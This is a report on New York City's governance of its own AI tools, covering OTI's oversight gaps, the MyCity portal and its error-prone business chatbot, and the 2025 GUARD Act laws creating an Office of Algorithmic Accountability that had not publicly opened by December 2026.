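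De La Rosa said the problem went back to the Adams administration. The Council asked for information about agencies' use of these technologies in June and December 2025 and received no answer to either request. The requests may have come out of the committee's hearings in those months, on automation and on privacy. She acknowledged the change of leadership but criticized "the inability for OTI to answer very basic questions" about policy. In her view, OTI has a directive to be a clearing house for how the city uses technology. Hanif, returning to a subject she had raised in 2024, called OTI's neutral stance "dangerous", given studies that found high false-positive rates for people from marginalized groups.

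In a statement to StateScoop later that day, OTI listed the AI Action Plan, the Local Law 35 reports and its work with the Council on the new accountability office, and said it looked forward to building on them under Gelobter. OTI did not mention the two unanswered requests. It also wrote that it had completed "nearly all" of the plan's actions, but its progress report from five months earlier showed 27 of 37 complete. De La Rosa said the committee would follow up with a letter asking for specific data.

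Foard's reading of Local Law 35 was well supported. The law requires each agency to report and gives OTI no power to punish one that leaves something out. Executive Order 3 is less clear. A CTO with the mayor's backing could plausibly read it as authority to order a faulty tool switched off. OTI's witnesses consistently gave the committee a narrower reading instead, which also meant OTI didn't have to answer for what other agencies do.

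### Did the privacy office lose reach?

On December 8, 2025, Gutiérrez held a joint hearing with Nantasha Williams, who chaired the Committee on Civil and Human Rights. They praised the chief privacy officer's staff for producing extensive guidance, toolkits and training. But they said that since the privacy office moved under OTI, the Council had heard "persistent concerns" that it lacks the same breadth of authority across agencies (New York City Council, 2025).

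Much of the criticism concerned agency privacy officers. By law, each agency has an official who decides what identifying information the agency may collect, share or disclose. The members listed several weaknesses in this arrangement:

- No uniform standard sets the qualifications for the job, and many of the officers have no legal or formal privacy credentials.
- The chief privacy officer does not have to review or approve their appointment.
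- They often spend less than half their time on privacy.

Members also discussed a case in which the city had exposed personal data to the public. They said the chief privacy officer can mediate and advise in such cases but often lacks the power to audit an agency or compel it to comply before harm occurs.

It is hard to tell how much of this the merger caused. The Council's account gives no example of a power that the privacy office had in the Mayor's Office of Operations and then lost at OTI. Agency privacy officers get their authority from law, so Adams could not have granted it by executive order, and moving the chief privacy officer back to City Hall would not remove it. The office may have lost informal influence, since a reluctant commissioner probably gives more weight to a call from an office beside the mayor's performance managers than to one from the technology agency. That is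 a reasonable guess at what members were hearing, but they published no evidence for it. The stronger finding is that the privacy office, much like OTI's algorithm team, depends on agencies' goodwill.

### MyCity, where OTI was also the builder

OTI writes guidance for other agencies on buying, testing and monitoring AI. It had to follow such guidance itself on MyCity, a project the mayor cared about.

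The city had planned to build the portal with its own staff. At the March 2024 budget hearing, Fraser said OTI had turned to outside companies because of workforce challenges, with $41 million set aside for development. By September 30, 2024, when the committee held a hearing on MyCity alone, the city had registered 97 contracts with 32 vendors and committed more than $60 million, according to the New York City Council (2024). OTI's witnesses could not give members a detailed breakdown.

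Outsiders had even less information. Brennan (2024) testified for the AI Now Institute that day, in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, that a search for MyCity in the city's public spending database had turned up just over 50 contracts worth a little more than $10 million. The search probably missed contracts that don't have "MyCity" in their descriptions, but a resident would search the same way.

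At the hearing, Fraser committed to a full roadmap by the end of 2024. He also said with full confidence that later versions of the portal would include a digital wallet, through which residents would receive benefits and payments. He had left the wallet out when he first described the plans, but later called it a "critical part" of the portal. Fraser had said that no contracts went beyond the assessment phase, but Gutiérrez pointed out that OTI already had a $5 million no-bid demonstration project for the wallet with MoCaFi, a financial technology company.

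The city comptroller's audit came out on December 30, 2025. The more than $100 million that OTI had spent by that October went through over 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. OTI had paid one vendor $2.5 million for the original roadmap and project plans. The auditors asked for these documents repeatedly but got no evidence that the vendor had delivered them. OTI eventually produced some quarterly roadmaps, all from 2025. OTI now told the comptroller that the wallet was an idea from early planning and that nobody had established a case for spending public money on it, but OTI had included the wallet in its budget plans for fiscal 2025 and 2026.

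OTI rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations. It argued that they had judged a flexible, step-by-step project by the standards of one with a fixed plan and had misread the phrase "one-stop shop". The second point is hard to accept, because Adams had used the phrase in the portal's launch video to promise a single place to search and apply for services. OTI had a better case on childcare. The auditors wanted the application form to warn families who looked ineligible, after 65,369 of 140,760 applications turned out to be ineligible. OTI replied that state law leaves eligibility decisions to social service agencies and that there are exceptions for special needs and homelessness. As the auditors said, a warning that blocked nobody would probably have been legal, but OTI was correct about the exceptions.

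### The chatbot

The portal's chatbot, which OTI launched in September 2023 using Microsoft's AI, answered questions from business owners. On March 8, 2024, Fraser told the committee that it was performing well and that restaurant owners had given positive feedback. Three weeks later the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. In one example that Brennan recounted in her testimony, it told a user that an employer could fire a worker for filing a sexual harassment complaint.

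Brennan also noted that the chatbot's entry in the city's yearly algorithm report described its training data as "proprietary to the vendor". OTI compiles that report, so it published the same kind of non-answer about its own product that Gutiérrez criticized other agencies for giving.

The auditors found the chatbot still unreliable in 2025. When they asked about business trash disposal, it replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. It failed to answer a question about summer camps when they wrote "kid 5 year old" but answered when they wrote "5 year old kid". This matters because many people in the city use English as a second language. In one batch of 48 questions that OTI had reviewed itself, the chatbot failed to answer 23, including one asking who the mayor was.

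OTI claimed accuracy above 95 percent and negative feedback of around 2.25 percent, while the auditors reported that 71 percent of the feedback was negative. Both feedback figures are consistent with the same data. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively, which is 71 percent of the ratings but a little over 2 percent of the questions. OTI assumed that users who left no rating were satisfied, while the auditors relied on a small group in which annoyed users are probably overrepresented. The dispute over accuracy is more damaging to OTI. When the auditors divided by the number of questions asked, which OTI had not done, accuracy for August fell to between 84.8 and 92.7 percent.

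OTI both set the city's policy for testing public websites and built the chatbot, and these roles conflicted most obviously over speed. The policy calls for an average page response of under three seconds, but in OTI's own tests the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load. OTI responded that this was a "complex" transaction, for which it allows 30 seconds. The auditors thought that clicking a button to open a chat window was a very simple transaction. If another agency had built the chatbot, OTI would have been the natural body to settle the disagreement.

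The auditors recommended red-teaming, or structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. OTI said it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. OTI had no plans to move the chatbot out of its trial phase.

In late January 2026, soon after taking office as mayor, Mamdani cited the chatbot as an example of waste while blaming Adams for a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at $500,000 and promised to get rid of it, which he did. Reporters and auditors had already documented the faults of the chatbot, the city's best-known AI tool. When City & State asked in July whether the administration had found any other agency's use of AI inappropriate, neither City Hall nor OTI responded.

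### The October 2026 hearing

On October 5, 2026, the Council met as a Committee of the Whole for a hearing on the risks of AI that lasted just over ten hours, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). AI companies and whistleblowers drew the most attention, but two bills on the agenda concerned the city's own operations. One would require city contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours. The other would require agencies to report how AI affects their workforce, according to Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026), published that morning. OTI planned to send the head of Cyber Command and a deputy commissioner for advisory services.

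The committee had considered the workforce question before. Members had raised a similar reporting bill with Foard in October 2024, and the committee's agenda for June 26, 2025, lists an oversight hearing devoted to automation's effects on the city's workforce.

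## What did the 2025 laws require, and have they been carried out?

The three laws in the GUARD Act (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure) together require New York City to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess agencies' algorithmic tools before use, write standards for agencies, list the systems it has assessed and take complaints from the public. The city missed the June 2026 deadline for opening the office. At the end of August, the city had money for six employees but had announced nothing about the office's work. By early December, no director, rule or opening date was publicly known.

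### The bill as Gutiérrez first proposed it

Gutiérrez was working on the idea before OTI published its AI Action Plan. She introduced a first version on October 19, 2023, three days after the plan came out, according to *NYC Council Introduction 1223* (2023), a page on the bill-tracking site intro.nyc. That bill expired at the end of the Council's session, and she reintroduced it in February 2024 as Introduction 199.

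New York City Council's *Int. No. 199* proposed an "office of algorithmic data integrity", mainly to look for discrimination. Agencies would provide data and tools, and the office would check them for biased decisions or a disproportionate impact on some people, then report its findings to the agency. It would also assess tools before deployment, investigate complaints of discriminatory outcomes and run a public platform for comments and questions. Several of these duties had belonged to the algorithms officer whose post Adams abolished. The bill would put them in the city charter, so an executive order could not remove them.

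The bill would also have moved the Local Law 35 report to the new office and required agencies to report tools they planned to use in the coming year as well as those already in use. The office would need this advance notice to assess tools before deployment, because it might otherwise learn of them a year later.

But the office could not have forced an agency to act. It could only have analyzed what agencies gave it, advised them and made recommendations. Its main leverage would have been public reports, the first within a year and then one every quarter.

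### OTI's objection

At the committee's hearing on October 28, 2024, Foard warned that the bill "may unintentionally dismantle" work OTI was already doing, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). He was referring to the risk-assessment and project-review process in the AI Action Plan and the staffing OTI had arranged for Local Law 35. He also said the new office would take over some of the investigative and enforcement duties that the charter assigns to the New York City Commission on Human Rights.

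Gutiérrez asked which unintended effects OTI had in mind and said she understood Adams to support a state bill for a similar office. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 199*, Foard replied that OTI supported the ultimate goal and was building out risk assessment in the second year of its plan. He said many AI tools already go through the same cybersecurity and privacy processes as other technology. He did not identify a clause that would dismantle anything, and he did not address the state bill.

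His worry about Local Law 35 had some basis, since agencies would have sent their filings to the new office. But the bill let the commissioner of DoITT (OTI's legal name) assign staff to that office, so OTI could have transferred its small team along with the work. The bill also let the mayor pick another agency to compile the yearly report. The argument about risk assessment looks weaker in hindsight, because OTI had still not finished the process eighteen months later.

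The better objection was the overlap with the Commission on Human Rights. Under the bill, two city bodies could have investigated the same complaint of unlawful discrimination, and there was no rule about which went first.

Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project supported creating a new office, though he agreed that it would take time to set up and that the city might need to sort out overlapping functions. In citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on the role of the Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity* (2024), he cited OTI's "somewhat erratic record" of implementing laws on AI. His group worried that Introduction 926, a companion bill on standards, relied too much on OTI. Maestro also went further than the Council's proposal, asking for real enforcement authority for the office and a temporary moratorium on AI in sensitive areas, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony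 by Darío Maestro* (2024).

Gutiérrez eventually responded to OTI by moving the work elsewhere. In *New York City Council passes landmark AI oversight package*, she told StateScoop that AI tools could not simply come under OTI: "It had to be separate." She said the Action Plan had a good set of recommendations, but that nobody was going to enforce them.

### What changed before the vote

The Committee on Technology amended and approved all three bills on November 25, 2025, and the full Council passed them the same day. The vote on Introduction 199 was 4 to 0 in committee and 48 to 0 in the Council, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The final version, summarized on the same page, differs from the original bill in several ways.

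| | Bill of February 2024 | Version the Council passed |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Office of algorithmic data integrity | Office of algorithmic accountability |
| Who sets it up | Commissioner of DoITT, in consultation with the commissioner of investigation | Not in the published summaries |
| Director | Mayor appoints, and names a successor within 90 days of a removal or resignation | Not in the published summaries |
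| Assessment before deployment | Yes, with no detail | Yes, covering the risks of the tool's intended use |
| Complaints | About outcomes that may be unlawfully discriminatory | About the city's use of algorithmic tools in general |
| Power over a faulty tool | Findings and recommendations | "Corrective action" |
| Reports | To the mayor, the Speaker and the public, within a year and then quarterly | Summary of assessment results to the mayor and the Council |

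The new wording on complaints is broader, so a resident could object to a tool that is merely inaccurate. The change may also have been meant to address the objection about human rights cases, though City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* still listed discrimination claims among the office's duties.

The companion bills changed too. The final version of Council Member Julie Menin's Introduction 926 makes the new office responsible for writing standards, which addresses the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's complaint about relying on OTI. Introduction 1024 originally called for a list of AI tools *approved* for use, updated every six months and naming who approved each one, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2024). The final version calls for a list of systems the office has *assessed*, which is a much weaker signal to the public because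 a tool can appear on the list after a poor assessment.

### What happens to a proposed tool

The Department of Environmental Protection already uses AI to help check residents' photos and videos of idling vehicles for possible enforcement. If another agency wanted similar software, the three laws would apply roughly in this order:

1. **Standards.** The agency has to meet the office's basic compliance standards while it develops or buys the software, and later when it deploys and uses it. New York City Council describes them as mandatory rules on fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation.
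2. **Assessment.** Before the agency starts using the software, the office assesses the risks of the intended use.
3. **Publication.** The office adds the system to its public list.
4. **Comments and complaints.** Residents can ask about the tool on a public platform. A driver who thinks the software misread a video could also file a complaint.
5. **Correction.** The office can take corrective action, and it reports a summary of its assessments to the mayor and the Council.

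Gutiérrez calls the standards "enforceable", but how to enforce them is the least clear part of the package. The published summaries do not define "corrective action", and they mention no fine or other penalty for an agency that refuses to cooperate. The phrase could mean that the office can order an agency to stop using a tool, a power OTI says it lacks. It could also mean that the office can only work with the agency on a fix, which would put it in a similar position to OTI's present team, but with a firmer legal basis.

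The summaries don't mention any exemptions either. The 2024 bill kept the exemptions in Local Law 35, and they probably still apply to the yearly report. If the office's list has similar limits on disclosure, police tools are the most likely to be missing from it.

The list will cover only systems that the office assessed before deployment, although StateScoop described it as a list of every AI tool the city uses. The child-welfare model that ACS has run since 2018 might not qualify. The office can still analyze tools already in use, so it could review that model and report on it, but residents would need both the list and the Local Law 35 report for a full account of the city's AI tools.

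The Council did not write the standards itself either. Maestro had complained that the legislation did not specify use standards or audit criteria, and City & State repeated the criticism when the bills passed. Leaving the details to specialists is defensible because the field changes so quickly, but agencies have no GUARD Act standards to meet until the office has staff to write them.

John Paul Farmer, chief technology officer under de Blasio, raised the opposite worry to Maestro's. He told City & State that he would watch whether reviews were fast enough for agencies' needs and whether the process left room to test low-risk uses. He also asked whether City Hall would give the office a real part in its decisions. The summaries give no time limit for an assessment, so the speed of reviews will depend heavily on staffing.

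### Is the office independent?

The Council's press release calls the office "independent". Under the 2024 bill, the mayor would appoint the director. The bill mentions the director's removal but sets no term of office or required grounds for dismissal, so the mayor could presumably dismiss a director at will. The head of OTI would establish the office and could assign employees to it, but the bill does not state that the office would be part of OTI.

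The summaries of the final law do not specify how the director is appointed or removed, or where the office sits in city government. Gutiérrez clearly wanted the office to be separate from OTI, but that separation would not by itself protect the director from the mayor. Nothing the Council has published about the final law shows that the director has such protection.

OTI has at least been involved in setting up the office, since it testified to the Council in March 2026 about when the office would open. Separation from OTI would matter most when the office had to judge one of OTI's products. For example, a director who reported to the CTO would have been in an awkward position when judging the MyCity chatbot.

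### How the bills became law

The three bills became Local Laws 188 (the office), 193 (the standards) and 195 (the list) of 2025, according to intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*. A mayor has 30 days to sign or veto a bill, which otherwise becomes law without a signature. City & State asked Adams's spokesperson whether he would sign and got no reply. Because the laws have 2025 numbers, Adams most likely either signed them or let the 30 days run out in December. The 2024 bill had a 180-day delay before taking effect. The same delay, counted from late December, would end in late June 2026, which fits the deadline City & State reported.

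A related law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), requires OTI to study how algorithmic tools affect city employees. The Council passed it on December 18, 2025, and Mamdani, who had since taken office as mayor, returned it unsigned on January 20, 2026. The study has to cover hiring, employees' daily work and what employees think of the tools. OTI must consult the Mayor's Office of Operations and the Department of Citywide Administrative Services, which handles much of the city's hiring.

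OTI must submit a report to the mayor and the Speaker within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself. The law expires once OTI submits the report.

Keith Powers had proposed a stricter bill in October 2024. It would have added workforce figures to the annual report on algorithmic tools, including the number of funded positions agencies eliminated because of a tool, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1099* (2024). The bill expired at the end of the session. The single study is easier to carry out, but it will not show whether job losses grow from one year to the next. The October 2026 bill on reporting AI's effects on agencies' workforces suggests that some members wanted more than Local Law 25 requires.

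In November, the Council announced that all its future AI legislation would "fit into" the new accountability office. Three weeks later, the Council assigned this study to OTI.

### Progress to December 2026

When the GUARD Act passed, Gutiérrez's office was already drafting a memo for Mamdani's transition team so that work on the new office would not stall. "You cannot govern technology with wishful thinking," she said in a statement to City & State, adding that the office would need staff.

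The people in charge of technology changed early in 2026. Gelobter reports to Julia Kerson, the Deputy Mayor for Operations, while Fraser eventually reported directly to Adams, according to City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy*. Kerson's new senior adviser on technology is Rashida Richardson, who had criticized the algorithms position under de Blasio as too weak. Richardson's job includes acting as a link between Kerson, OTI and the Mayor's Office of Operations, so she is well placed to press for a stronger office.

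OTI told the Council in March that the new office would exist by June. In July, City & State found no evidence that it existed. City Hall and OTI turned down requests to interview Gelobter and Richardson and did not detail their progress on the GUARD Act. Gutiérrez was still optimistic. She said the city was in a better position than under Adams and that Gelobter seemed "genuinely excited about guardrails".

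City Hall told City & State in July that the office was moving ahead and that the budget had six positions for it. By August 31 City Hall had announced nothing more, City & State reported, and had given no public reason for missing the deadline. The budget's timing may explain part of the delay, because the $1.4 million for those positions came in the budget for the fiscal year that began on July 1, after the office was due to open. But OTI would have known the budget calendar when it promised the June date in March.

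Six people would also have a lot to do. Agencies reported 86 tools for 2025, or about 14 per employee, and the office would have to assess new tools, write the standards and answer complaints as well.

By October, much of the Council's attention was on private AI companies. Menin, the sponsor of the standards bill, had become Speaker. At the hearing on October 5, she questioned representatives of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta under oath about catastrophic risk and insurance, according to EPIC, a privacy group that also testified.

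City Hall may have hired people despite the lack of news since August. It hired Richardson without an announcement, and City & State confirmed her role from her LinkedIn profile. But residents need to be able to find an office that takes complaints, and by early December the city had not publicly told them where to go.

The yearly report on algorithmic tools will be an early test of the handover to the new office. The Council said that Local Law 35 would move there, but in March 2026 OTI was still managing the report under Executive Order 3, according to its *LL35 Report 2025* (2026). Agencies' next filings are due on December 31.
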